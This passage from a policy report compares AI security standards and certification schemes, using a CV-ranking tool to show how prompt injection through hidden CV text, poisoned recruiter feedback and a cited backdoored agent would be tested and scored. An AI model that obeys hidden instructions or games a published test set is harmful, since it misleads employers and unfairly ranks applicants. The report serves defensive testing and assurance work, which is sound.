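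A baseline may lead organisations to do only what it lists. The vendor could satisfy ETSI by checking that each rating is complete and comes from a valid account, which wouldn't catch ratings sent from a stolen account. It would have no particular reason to rank the same test CVs every month, although in the register that check prevented far more harm than the CV filter. A baseline also goes out of date. ETSI's text has hardly changed since January 2025, and ETSI (2026) announced a further report to apply its principles to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary.

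A risk-based process fits the particular system better. The vendor would find that the feedback channel deserves more money than the CV filter, and could revise that judgment when new attacks appeared. Megas and colleagues leave "AI" undefined so that their profile stays useful as the technology changes.

But under NIST's outline, each vendor chooses the quality metrics that its model is expected to meet before deployment. One vendor might refuse to release a tool if more than 1 in 100 hidden instructions changed a ranking, while a competitor allowed 1 in 5. Both would have followed the process, so knowing this would do little to help an employer compare the two products. The process also takes skilled staff, and NIST's overlays assume that the organisation already has a security programme and a full set of ordinary controls, which a small vendor may lack.

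So far, NIST's approach has not kept up with agents any better than ETSI's. NIST's profile is still a draft, and its overlays for agents are scheduled last.

The two designs overlap more than their labels suggest. ETSI requires developers and operators to analyse threats, and NIST builds its overlays on a baseline of ordinary controls. For the CV vendor, the choice mostly affects the order of work:

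| Starting point | What the vendor would do first | What it could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | List its assets, limit the tool's permissions, re-test the language model, and warn employers about hidden instructions it can't stop | Outside testers, a fresh test after changing the language model |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Read the advice on poisoning and prompt injection, then choose defences | Any particular defence |
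| NIST profile | Rank the 106 outcomes and begin with those rated 1 | Any outcome it moves down the list |
| NIST overlays | Set a maximum success rate for known attacks and hold back releases that exceed it | A strict maximum |
| AESIA's guide | Trace each harm to applicants back to a weakness and a control | Outside review of its answers |

The warning to employers may be the most useful item in the table. ETSI requires developers to tell system operators about threats the developers can't resolve, and requires operators to tell their users. Recruiters would then know that a CV can manipulate the ranking, which gives them a reason to read some of the lowest-ranked CVs.

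## How can security be tested, and what counts as a pass?

Testing can find attacks that work, but no practical number of tests can show that every attack will fail. A vendor can only show that attackers with a certain amount of knowledge, access and effort succeed less often than a stated limit. ETSI requires the CV vendor to test its tool but sets no such limit, so the vendor could call the tool tested after trying three hostile CVs or 300.

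### Too many inputs to try

According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an image with n pixels can take 256³ⁿ forms, because each pixel has three colour values with 256 levels each. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that number has more than 362,000 digits. Text is no easier to test exhaustively, since a hidden instruction of 20 words, each from a list of 10,000, can take 10⁸⁰ forms.

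Ordinary software, like an AI model, accepts too many inputs to test one by one. But programmers can read the code, find groups of inputs that it handles the same way, and test a few from each. If a form rejects ages above 120, trying 120 and 121 covers most of what could go wrong at that limit. Testers can't find such groups by reading a model's parameters, and one wording of an instruction may fail while a nearly identical one succeeds.

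It can also be hard to tell whether an attack has succeeded. ETSI (2025), in a catalogue of its work on AI security, notes that testers of AI systems don't know all the right results in advance. For example, nobody can say exactly where a CV belongs in a ranking. The vendor can instead rank each CV with and without the hidden instruction and count how often the instruction moves it up. Language models can answer the same question slightly differently each time, so the vendor should also rank the unchanged CV several times and count only movements larger than this ordinary variation.

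### What a test has to specify

A success rate means little without the conditions behind it. For hidden instructions in CVs, a test specification would have to fix seven things:

- the attacker's knowledge, such as which language model the tool uses
- the attacker's access, such as whether they can see the rankings
- the attacker's budget of attempts, time and computing power
- the measure of success, such as moving up ten places or reaching the shortlist
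- the sample of CVs and instructions, and how the testers chose it
- the threshold for passing
- the events that trigger a new test

Changing one of these can produce a very different figure for the same system. For example, Hu and colleagues allowed 32 attempts per request and got a figure of 92.7% for their backdoored agent, which would have been lower if they had allowed only one.

### The tests in the European draft

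Clause 11 of CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, has headings for five kinds of test. The right-hand column suggests what each could mean for the CV tool:

| Heading in the draft | Possible test of the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Poisoning resistance testing | Retrain a copy on feedback that includes false ratings, and see whether the vendor's checks catch them |
| Adversarial testing | Compare rankings with and without manipulated text |
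| Confidentiality testing | Try to tell which applications were in the training data |
| Model or algorithm exploitation testing | Submit CVs built to take as long as possible to process |
| Composite and red-team testing | Let a red team, a group that plays the attacker, combine a stolen password with false feedback |

In Clause 11, only adversarial testing has subheadings, which cover choosing relevant attacks, designing and running tests, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. The clause has no heading for generative AI, although the clause on defences does. The vendor could reasonably treat prompt injection as an adversarial attack, because CEN-CENELEC defines evasion as altering a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. But the draft's definition of an adversarial example requires a "small perturbation", and a hidden paragraph may not be small.

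CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But the part on acceptance criteria for tests is less than a page long, so it can hardly contain a threshold for every attack and every kind of high-risk system.

Different tests also need different measures. In a confidentiality test, the testers might receive 1,000 applications from the training data and 1,000 others, and have to work out which were used in training. An attack that identified 20 of the training applications with certainty and guessed the rest would be right about 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance, yet 20 people would have lost their privacy. A better measure is how many training applications an attack can identify while wrongly flagging very few others.

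### Checking conformity with ETSI's standard

TS 104 216, the companion to ETSI's baseline standard EN 304 223, is meant to guide the evaluation and validation of AI systems against that baseline. It was still in development in January 2026, according to the British public-sector news site Wired-Gov.

Its task is difficult because the baseline's firm requirements barely specify what to test. They require testing before release and before deployment. Developers and system operators also have to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the CV vendor can't rely solely on its supplier's results. Two provisions describe what to look for, but ETSI only recommends them. One is to check whether outputs let people reconstruct non-public parts of the model or its training data, and the other is to check whether outputs give users unintended influence over the system.

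An assessor could use the vendor's records to confirm that a test took place before release and covered the right version, but judging the quality of the test is harder. To check the baseline's broad requirement to withstand attacks, an assessor would need a set of attacks, a measure of success and a pass threshold. ETSI's standard would be much easier to enforce if TS 104 216 provided these. If it only listed the records to request, a vendor could pass with a weak test.

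### What mathematical proof can add

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. Part 1 gives an overview of methods, part 2 covers formal verification, and part 3, still a draft in December 2025, covers statistical methods.

In the approach ISO/IEC describes in part 2, a developer models the network mathematically and defines a requirement, for example that the network still recognises a particular picture of a car after a rotation of up to 5 degrees. A program then returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A proof covers every rotation in that range, including those nobody tried. A counterexample gives the developer a specific failure to fix.

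The guarantee is local and applies only to that picture, whereas a global guarantee holds for all possible inputs. Global guarantees are easier to define when each input has a clear meaning, which a single pixel does not. In a system that prevents aircraft collisions, for example, the developer can list the valid values for each input.

Part 2 acknowledges that formal methods can be hard to scale. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Exact methods can rule out most patterns without checking each one, but they work best on networks with hundreds or thousands of units. Approximate methods give more inconclusive results but can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually for very small changes to the input. Large language models are far larger, with billions of parameters.

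Besides the obstacle of size, the CV tool's vendor would have to define mathematically which texts count as manipulation and which rankings count as wrong. The vendor could still prove useful properties of simpler parts of the system, such as the ordinary code that checks a form with fixed fields.

### How many trials are enough?

For the ranking itself, the vendor has to rely on samples. The draft of part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) requires developers to set thresholds before the verification stage and justify them. Developers must also cover as much of the system's intended use as possible and check each part of it against its own threshold, because an average can hide a weakness. If a tenth of the test CVs were in Spanish and attacks succeeded on 10% of those but on no others, the overall rate would be only 1%.

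Suppose the vendor tries n independent attacks and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a successful attack, an attack success rate of up to 1% remains possible. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

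| Clean trials | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The risk register for the CV tool assumed 100 doctored CVs a year. Even after 300 trials with no successful manipulation, the vendor couldn't rule out a more than 50% chance that a doctored CV would manipulate a ranking in the first year.

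A product can pass even if a few attacks succeed. To show that the attack success rate is below 1%, the vendor could run 299 trials with no successes, 473 with at most one, or 773 with at most three. The longer tests cost more, but a good product is less likely to fail them. A product with a true rate of 0.5% would pass the shortest test 22% of the time and the longest about 46% of the time.

These figures assume that the trials are independent. If the vendor pastes each of 30 instructions into ten CVs, it runs 300 trials. But an instruction that fails in one CV will probably fail in the other nine, so the true upper bound may be closer to 10% than to 1%.

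Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. A tool with a true attack success rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a successful attack. If the vendor made ten versions with the same rate and tested each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one would pass is 40%. A specification should therefore require vendors to report every run, including the failures.

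### Attackers choose their inputs

Even these bounds are optimistic, because they apply only to attacks drawn at random from the same population as the test. If one wording in a thousand works, a test of 300 random wordings has a 74% chance of finding none that work. An attacker with a copy of the same language model could try 10,000 wordings and expect to find about ten that work. They could then put the best one in every application and share it online. The success rate for applicants who use it might be close to 100%, even though the vendor measured a rate of zero in its test.

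Adaptive attackers know about a defence and keep changing their inputs until one gets past it. In recent studies of language models, defences that stopped nearly every attack in a fixed set often failed against most attacks that researchers tailored to them.

Fixed collections of attacks are still useful for comparing versions of a product and noticing when an old weakness returns. But an acceptance test also needs people or programs that can adapt their attacks, with a stated budget. For example, two skilled testers with a copy of the language model might find no reliable attack in ten days. This result shows an employer what kind of attacker the tool has withstood, though it doesn't give a success rate. The vendor can also use it in ETSI's risk scoring, which rates attacks by the time, expertise and knowledge they take.

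### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the version the vendor tested. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and help operators prepare for it, for example through preview access, but it requires operators to tell users before updating a model. On a lenient reading, an employer could install an update that nobody had tested for security, as long as it told its recruiters first.

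Updates by a third-party supplier are especially hard to detect. If the vendor uses a language model through an API, the supplier could replace the model without changing its name, and the vendor has no file whose hash it could check. The vendor can ask in its contract for a fixed version and advance notice of updates.

The vendor can also test a set of 50 hostile CVs every week and raise an alarm if three or more succeed. If the normal success rate is 1%, there would be a false alarm in about 1.4% of weeks, or less than once a year. If an update pushed the rate up to 10%, the first weekly test would have an 89% chance of catching it. The test would have only about an 8% chance of catching a rise to 2%, so the vendor should still repeat the full test after any known change of model.

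When a network learns continuously, ISO/IEC's draft requires developers to test the updated version on both earlier and current kinds of data, and to keep the results. For the CV tool, testing on older CVs would show whether retraining had weakened a defence, and testing on newer ones would show whether the tool could handle what applicants now send. Companies also often store a model's parameters with less numerical precision to make it cheaper to run, and the draft recommends checking whether this has affected robustness.

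ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) sets out a method for assessing a system automatically and continually. ETSI (2026) argued in its announcement that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing. Automation suits routine checks like the weekly set of CVs, but it is less suited to replacing a red team, which is valuable because it tries things nobody has listed.

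The AI Act gives vendors a legal reason to plan their changes. Under the definition ETSI reproduces, a modification is "substantial" only if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. If a vendor described its weekly retraining in that assessment, including the tests it would run and the limits it would apply, it would have a good argument that routine updates aren't substantial. The argument would be weaker for an unexpected switch to another supplier's model.

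### A test plan for the CV tool

The CV vendor can derive its thresholds from its acceptance criteria. In the earlier example, it accepted a risk only if it altered fewer than 50 rankings a year on average. With 100 doctored CVs a year, nearly half could succeed without breaking that rule. With 2,000, the success rate would have to stay below 2.5%. The vendor should use the stricter figure because one popular post about a trick could prompt that many attempts. In 300 trials, two successes give an upper bound on the success rate of about 2.1% and three give about 2.6%, so the vendor can accept at most two.

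| Test | Attacker | Sample | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, fixed set | An applicant who knows nothing about the model | 300 CVs, each with a different instruction | At most 2 reach the shortlist because of the instruction |
| Hidden instructions, adaptive | Two skilled testers with a copy of the language model and ten days | Their best instruction, in 120 new CVs | None reaches the shortlist because of it |
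| Poisoned feedback | Someone with a stolen recruiter account for a month | 40 retrained copies of the tool | The vendor's checks catch all 40 attacks |
| Confidentiality | A competitor with a customer account | 1,000 applications from the training data and 1,000 others | The attack identifies at most 20 of the first group while wrongly naming 10 of the second |
| Permissions | Someone who fully controls the model's output | Each forbidden database operation, once | The database refuses them all |

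The tool may well fail the adaptive test. The vendor could then put a fixed form between the CV and the ranking model, or have recruiters check the top candidates against their CVs, and test again. The test applies to the whole system, including the people who check its results, so a product with a weak model can still pass.

The requirement for 40 retrained copies also follows from the acceptance criteria. If the vendor checks for poisoning every two weeks and always catches it, poisoning alters about 15 rankings a year on average. But even after 30 test runs without a miss, the checks could still miss one attack in ten, and a missed attack could affect all 20,000 applicants. The average could then be as high as 54 rankings a year, which is over the limit. With 40 runs without a miss, that upper figure falls to about 44.

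The vendor's other limit is that a single incident must not affect more than 1,000 people. No number of clean runs can establish this, because one missed attack could exceed the limit. The vendor would need a restriction that its software always enforces. The permissions test needs only one attempt per operation, because the database applies the same rule every time.

Retraining 40 copies is probably the most expensive part of the plan, so a small vendor may have to choose where to focus its testing. ETSI's report TR 103 910 describes risk-based testing, which concentrates effort where failure is most likely or most harmful (Fraunhofer FOKUS, *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*). Given the figures in the risk register, this approach favours testing the feedback channel, even though hostile CVs are much cheaper to test.

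### Should a standard set the thresholds?

The vendor chose every threshold in this plan, and a competitor could choose weaker ones. A common threshold would let employers compare products, which is why Beltrán Pardo and colleagues asked for measurable security baselines modelled on car safety ratings. It would also help the authorities, who could repeat the test to show that more than two attacks in 300 succeed. Without a common threshold, they have to argue about the state of the art to show that a vendor's security isn't "appropriate".

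One objection to setting a limit on attack success rates is that it gives false precision. Two vendors could both report a rate of 1% when one had used crude instructions copied from the internet and the other had hired testers who adapted their attacks to the system. The right limit also depends on the product. A rate of 2.5% might be tolerable for a ranking that recruiters review, but not for an agent that pays invoices.

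Vendors might also optimise for the test. If a standard published its 300 hostile test instructions, a vendor could build a filter that blocked only those and report a perfect score. The 3/n rule would no longer apply, because the vendor had fitted its defence to the sample, and the tool might still obey hostile instructions that weren't on the list.

These are good reasons not to impose one number on every AI system, but they don't justify leaving numbers out. A general standard could fix the test method and require vendors to report the observed rate, the upper bound and the attacker's budget. Standards for particular uses, such as recruitment, could then set the limits. Testers could keep some attacks secret and replace them regularly, although a vendor that failed would need enough detail to fix the problem.

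ISO/IEC's draft requires developers to justify their thresholds in writing, which makes it harder for a vendor to lower its threshold after a bad result. But an employer comparing two CV tools would still have no common scale, because each tool would be tested with a different threshold and different attacks.

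## What do existing certificates prove about an AI system?

An employer that can't compare two vendors' test results may ask for a certificate instead. Common certificates show that a company manages security or AI in an orderly way, or that one version of a product meets a list of claims. They can be good evidence about passwords, backups and database permissions, but they don't routinely show how often a hidden instruction in a CV changes a ranking. The EU has no AI certification scheme that would show this.

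### Certificates for organisations

A company seeking ISO/IEC 27001 certification first chooses which offices, teams and systems its security management will cover. It then assesses the risks to information within that scope and selects controls. It lists them in a "statement of applicability", where it must also justify leaving out any of the standard's 93 controls. An outside auditor reads the documents, then checks whether people follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter annual audits in between.

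The auditor mainly checks that the company does what it decided to do. At the CV vendor, the auditor might ask for the latest risk assessment and the list of people with access to the 40,000 applications. If the vendor's own procedure requires a security test before each release, the auditor would ask for the test records, but wouldn't normally upload a hostile CV.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to managing AI. It has 38 controls of its own, on subjects such as the origin of data and relations with suppliers, and it requires the company to assess how its AI systems affect people. This makes the audit more relevant to the CV tool, because the vendor has to consider how a bad ranking affects an applicant. But the vendor still sets its own criteria, so it could accept a tool that follows one in five hidden instructions and keep its certificate.

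A certificate's scope can also exclude work on the model itself. If it covers "hosting and customer support", the auditor may never have met the team that fine-tunes the model. Auditors check only a sample of records, so they can miss failures even within the scope. Suppose the vendor released 60 versions in a year and skipped the security test for three of them. An auditor who checks the records of ten randomly chosen versions has a 57% chance of seeing none of the three.

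### Common Criteria: certificates for products

The Common Criteria (2022), which ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international standard for evaluating a product's security. *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a guide from the evaluation laboratory atsec, describes it as a common language for security requirements, with catalogues of standard requirements to choose from.

The vendor makes its choice in a document called a security target, which describes the product, the threats to it, the assumptions about how customers will use it, and the security functions the vendor claims. A protection profile is a reusable set of requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. Customers or governments can write one so that vendors of competing products have to make the same claims.

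The assumptions in a security target matter as much as its claims. If the CV vendor assumed that every document comes from a trusted source, the evaluator would have no reason to test the tool against hidden instructions, and the tool could earn a certificate that doesn't cover its most obvious weakness. A protection profile written by employers could prevent this by requiring tools to cope with hostile applicants.

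Evaluators check the product against its security target, then look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. This vulnerability analysis has five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At the first level, evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses. At higher levels, they also study the design, work more methodically and assume a stronger attacker.

### Scoring the attacker

Evaluators express the attacker's strength as "attack potential", a total of points for five factors. ETSI's risk method, which produced the earlier scores for the CV tool, uses the same factors:

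| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Critical secrets known to very few people: 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access: 0 | Difficult access: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of custom-built equipment: 9 |

The easiest successful attack determines the result. The EU's scheme, called EUCC, then converts the level of vulnerability analysis into one of the Cybersecurity Act's assurance levels:

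| Points for the easiest attack | Attackers the product resists | Highest level it can pass | EUCC level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | None | None | No certificate |
| 10–13 | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 | Substantial |
| 14–19 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.3 | High |
| 20–24 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 | High |
| 25 or more | High | AVA_VAN.5 | High |

A product certified at the EUCC level "high" might resist only enhanced-basic attackers or withstand several experts with custom-built equipment, so a buyer should ask for the AVA_VAN level too.

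Poisoning the recruiters' feedback scored 14 points earlier. If that were the easiest attack, the CV tool could reach the "high" level. But hiding an instruction in a CV scored 0 points, so the tool would fail at every level if its security target included the requirement that applicants can't manipulate the ranking.

Suppose the vendor then put a fixed form between the CV and the ranking model, and the best remaining attack required two weeks (2 points), an expert (6 points) and some restricted information about the form (3 points). The total would be 11 points, enough for "substantial". But if the expert posted the successful wording online, any applicant could copy it in a minute, and the score would return to 0.

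Published attacks lower the scores of ordinary software too, but the vendor can usually fix the faulty code. The CV vendor may be able to block only that wording, and a slightly different one might still work. Smartcard evaluators score finding an attack separately from repeating it, which makes this difference visible. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) adapts the general method to those products, using evaluators' experience and industry input. Evaluators of AI would need similar guidance, because two laboratories could otherwise score the same attack very differently.

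### EUCC in practice

The European Commission built EUCC on an older agreement under which national authorities recognised each other's Common Criteria certificates. Vendors have been able to use the voluntary scheme since 27 February 2025. The Commission's *Cybersecurity certification framework* lists firewalls, databases, operating systems, smartcards and biometric systems among the products EUCC covers.

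ENISA's *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025), a collection of interviews with people who run and use the schemes, reports that the first certificates have appeared. Philippe Blot of ENISA's certification unit explains in his interview that EUCC mostly covers how to certify, not what to certify. It is therefore flexible enough to accept an AI product, but the quality of the certificate depends on the security target or protection profile.

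Blot also says that EUCC, after intense discussions, left out the "basic" level, the only one that allows self-assessment. Every EUCC certificate therefore involves an outside evaluation. ENISA plans rules for certifying software at the highest Common Criteria level, which would matter more to AI vendors than the existing rules for chips.

### Where AI strains the method

An evaluator can easily check a claim such as "the tool can't delete records". Checking "the tool ranks applicants correctly" is much harder, because nobody has a complete list of correct rankings. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues similarly write that AI systems "are not always complete, predictable and repeatable". The vendor could claim only that hidden text won't move a CV further in the ranking than ordinary variation does, but that claim wouldn't cover misleading text that a recruiter can see.

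Attacks that succeed only some of the time are also hard to rate, because attack potential measures how much effort an attack takes, not how often it succeeds. If 2% of hidden instructions work, an attacker needs 50 attempts on average. A job applicant with one attempt will probably fail, while someone with a customer account could make 50 attempts in an afternoon. An evaluator can reflect some of this in the points for time and opportunity, but the method has no general rule for turning a success rate into a pass or a fail.

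Biometric systems show that evaluators can assess a system even if it sometimes makes mistakes. They measure how often a fingerprint reader accepts the wrong person or a fake finger, and ISO/IEC 19989 adapts the Common Criteria for this purpose. The comparison is limited because two fingerprints either belong to the same person or don't, while there is no definite answer to whether an applicant should be ranked eighth.

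Updates are probably the biggest problem for certifying AI systems. A certificate applies to the version the laboratory evaluated, and an EUCC certificate can last up to five years. A CV tool that retrains every week would go through about 260 versions in that time. EUCC has procedures for reviewing changes, and a certificate can cover a vendor's process for issuing patches. But a patch changes code that an evaluator can compare line by line, whereas retraining can change every parameter in the model.

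The vendor could treat the model as a replaceable part and seek a certificate for the software around it. An evaluator could check that this software accepts only signed models, can restore earlier versions and limits database permissions. These measures are mature and suit the Common Criteria well, and retraining the model doesn't affect them.

### Attempts to certify AI

A team took a similar approach in a session at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome on 1 October 2026. Their abstract, *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), describes a modular protection profile they wrote for systems based on machine learning. They propose ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing directed at the AI-specific assets defined in CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, whereas most current work tries to exploit the model itself.

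This is a practical starting point, because laboratories already know how to test whether someone can replace a file or reach a database. Such tests could show that a stolen account is enough to alter the CV tool's training data. It is less clear what they would show about a hostile CV, which arrives through the upload page like any other CV. If the profile treated the ranking as an asset, evaluators could submit hostile CVs, but they would still have to decide how many successful manipulations amount to a failure. The list of assets could also change before CEN-CENELEC's draft standard is final. Its catalogue entry gives a publication date of 12 January 2027.

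One example in ENISA's *European Approach to AI Cybersecurity* (2024) is a private clinic that rents a cloud platform to train a model on X-rays and on patients' age, gender and body mass. The model detects osteoporosis, and the clinic sells it to other clinics. The model could be a medical device that needs an outside assessment, but the platform is in principle outside the AI Act. ENISA suggested certifying the platform under the planned EU cloud scheme.

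The example shows that evidence about one product can be scattered across several places. A buyer would need to know that the platform was secure, that the clinic trained the model safely, and that the finished tool resisted attack. A certificate for the platform would cover only the first point. ENISA named retraining, the supply chain and overlapping laws as challenges.

In January 2025, Pascu presented the preliminary results of this feasibility study. EUCC would need new security requirements and protection profiles for AI, and the cloud scheme would need similar extensions. Evaluators would need standards written for machine learning and a way to combine certificates for different components. Pascu called the results encouraging but stressed that this was "not a full-fledged AI cybersecurity scheme".

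ENISA planned to publish the study and open a consultation in early 2025. In June 2026, the AI study was not among the six entries in *Reports & Analysis*, ENISA's list of publications on certification.

### Cloud schemes and the German criteria

Cloud certification suits many AI products better than EUCC does, because customers often use these products online without installing anything. But the EU's cloud scheme isn't ready. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) reported in February that the final draft was still pending and that member states disagreed about whether the scheme should go beyond technical matters. This dispute, which has little to do with AI, is delaying the scheme that ENISA wanted to extend to AI.

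Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has had criteria for AI cloud services, known as AIC4, since 2021. They supplement C5, the office's general cloud security criteria, which providers also have to meet. AIC4 covers security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. Providers have to consider attacks such as poisoning and adversarial examples, test their models and take countermeasures.

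The result is an auditor's report, not a certificate. A "type 1" report covers the design of the provider's controls on a given date, and a "type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A type 2 report is more informative than an ISO certificate because it describes the auditor's tests and any exceptions. For example, if the auditor found that the CV vendor had skipped three security tests, an employer could read about it in the report.

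AIC4 is the closest of these schemes to what the CV tool needs, but it has no common pass mark for resistance to attacks. Each provider sets targets for its own service, and the auditor checks whether the provider has followed the criteria. The 2021 catalogue also predates the term "prompt injection", so an employer would have to check whether the provider's tests included hidden instructions.

### The wait for an EU scheme

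An EU certification scheme starts with a request from the Commission, and Bezombes and colleagues noted in 2023 that the Commission had not requested one for AI. ENISA then convenes about 20 to 30 experts, who normally spend 9 to 12 months on a draft. The draft goes out for public comment, and national authorities give an opinion on it. After another public consultation, the Commission turns it into law.

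EUCC took about four and a half years from request to adoption, even though it built on more than 20 years of experience with an existing standard. According to Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification*, it is the only scheme adopted since 2019, and the schemes for cloud services, 5G and digital identity have stalled.

The European Commission lists the "stalled implementation" of certification among its reasons for revising the Cybersecurity Act. Its proposal of 20 January, *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), is meant to speed up procedures and improve the maintenance of schemes. Mondaq's *EU Commission Proposes Revised Cybersecurity Act to Bolster EU Cyber Resilience* reports that ENISA would have 12 months by default to prepare a draft scheme. Maintenance needs attention, since Blot said that ENISA was already working on a third amendment to EUCC in the scheme's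 first year of operation.

The proposal would also let organisations certify their overall "cyber posture", which would help them show compliance with other EU security laws. This could save companies much paperwork, but it would add another certificate about the organisation, when AI buyers need evidence about the product more.

Faster procedures would come too late for the CV vendor. *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reports a provisional plan for a parliamentary committee vote in January 2027 and a plenary vote in March. Even if the Commission requested an AI scheme the day after the plenary vote and ENISA took 12 months to draft it, the draft would arrive in March 2028, about three months after the vendor's duties under the AI Act begin.

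EUCC may gain legal weight sooner, because ENISA is running pilots to determine when an EUCC certificate could show compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act. Compliance with that act can count towards the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. But a certificate for the software around the CV tool's model shouldn't count as proof that the model resists crafted inputs.

### How the schemes match ENISA's elements

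The table compares four established schemes with the elements that ENISA's work on AI security calls for. "Covered" means the scheme deals with the subject, not that every certified company handles it well.

| Element | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EUCC | Germany's AIC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Partly covered: the company classifies information, not AI systems | Partly covered: it assesses effects on people but has no fixed classes | Partly covered: levels describe the evaluation, not the danger of the use | Absent: the same criteria apply to every service |
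| Risk management | Covered: the company must assess and treat information risks | Covered: this includes risks from AI | Partly covered: the vendor analyses threats to the product, not harm to people | Partly covered: the provider assesses attacks, but not each customer's use |
| Algorithm security | Partly covered: controls protect files, but don't address crafted inputs | Partly covered: the company addresses AI risks with defences it chooses | Partly covered: only if the security target includes it | Covered: robustness against attacks has its own criteria |
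| Traceability | Partly covered: inventories list assets, but not the history of training data | Covered: controls address where data came from | Partly covered: the certificate identifies a version, not its training data | Partly covered: data sources count, but a supplier's model may hide its own |
| Testing | Partly covered: the company tests software, with no AI methods | Partly covered: the company tests AI by its own measures | Partly covered: outsiders attack the product, but lack rules for success rates | Partly covered: the provider tests the model, with no common pass mark |
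| Assessor competence | Partly covered: auditors need security knowledge, not AI knowledge | Partly covered: auditors need AI knowledge, not skill in attacking models | Partly covered: laboratories prove skill in security testing, not in machine learning | Partly covered: auditors follow professional rules that don't test attack skills |

Combining certificates would fill some gaps. If a vendor had both ISO/IEC 42001 certification and an AIC4 report, at least one of them would cover each of risk management, algorithm security and traceability. But no combination fully covers testing or assessors' competence, and these two gaps make each other worse. Without common tests, it is hard to check whether an assessor is able to test AI systems.

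### Who is competent to assess AI?

Bezombes and colleagues (2023) worried that no adequate standard described what an assessor of AI security should know. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, helps fill this gap (ISO/IEC, 2025). It applies to the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 and adds to the general rules for certification bodies in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

ISO/IEC 42006 covers general and specific technical competence, how staff demonstrate their knowledge and experience, and the use of outside experts. It also has clauses on conflicts of interest and the scope of a certificate. A mandatory annex covers audit length, which makes it harder for certification bodies to win customers by offering very short audits. The British Standards Institution's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) justifies specific competence criteria by calling this "a new certification market".

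The standard fills only part of the gap, because it concerns auditors of management systems. Such an auditor should be able to tell whether the CV vendor has a sensible process for testing its tool against hidden instructions, but finding a wording that defeats the tool takes a different skill. EUCC laboratories employ people who break into products, but these people may know little about machine learning. Assessing the CV tool would require a person or team with both kinds of knowledge.

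Notified bodies, which carry out the outside assessments under the AI Act, face the same shortage and also a deadline. In its November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, the European Commission acknowledged delays in designating authorities and assessment bodies. It also plans guidelines on the competence these bodies need and how countries should designate them, according to a Commission list. The guidelines would be most useful if they came out before countries designate the bodies.

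It is unclear how many notified bodies will be ready. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, commented on the amendment in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* in May 2026, before it became law. It thinks countries are unlikely to finish designating bodies in time, and that the bodies are unlikely to finish their assessments in time. It also expects bottlenecks, and more complicated assessments because the harmonised standards are late. Team-NB's members have an interest in easier designation, but the Commission's account of delays supports their concern. The temporary permission for existing bodies, which runs until January 2028, eases the shortage but does not show that those bodies can test a model.

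Even if there were plenty of competent notified bodies, they would not assess most kinds of listed high-risk system, because only some biometric systems on the list need outside assessment, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the share of high-risk systems that providers assess themselves. The share could be large, since it includes systems for schools, employers, banks and public authorities.

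Outside assessors can have a conflict of interest, because a provider can take its business elsewhere if they are too strict. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), a legal article, notes that scholars have criticised the use of private assessors who have contracts with the providers they assess. The same problem exists in ISO certification and EUCC, although under EUCC national authorities supervise assessors and review each other's work. Supervision and public reports are a better response to this problem than self-assessment, in which the provider assesses itself.

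### What the CV vendor could show a buyer

| Evidence | Could the vendor get it? | What an employer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Yes | The vendor manages information security within the stated scope |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Yes | The vendor has considered the tool's effects on applicants and assigned responsibility for them |
| EUCC certificate for the software around the model | Possibly, for a version that customers install | A laboratory tested functions such as access control in that version |
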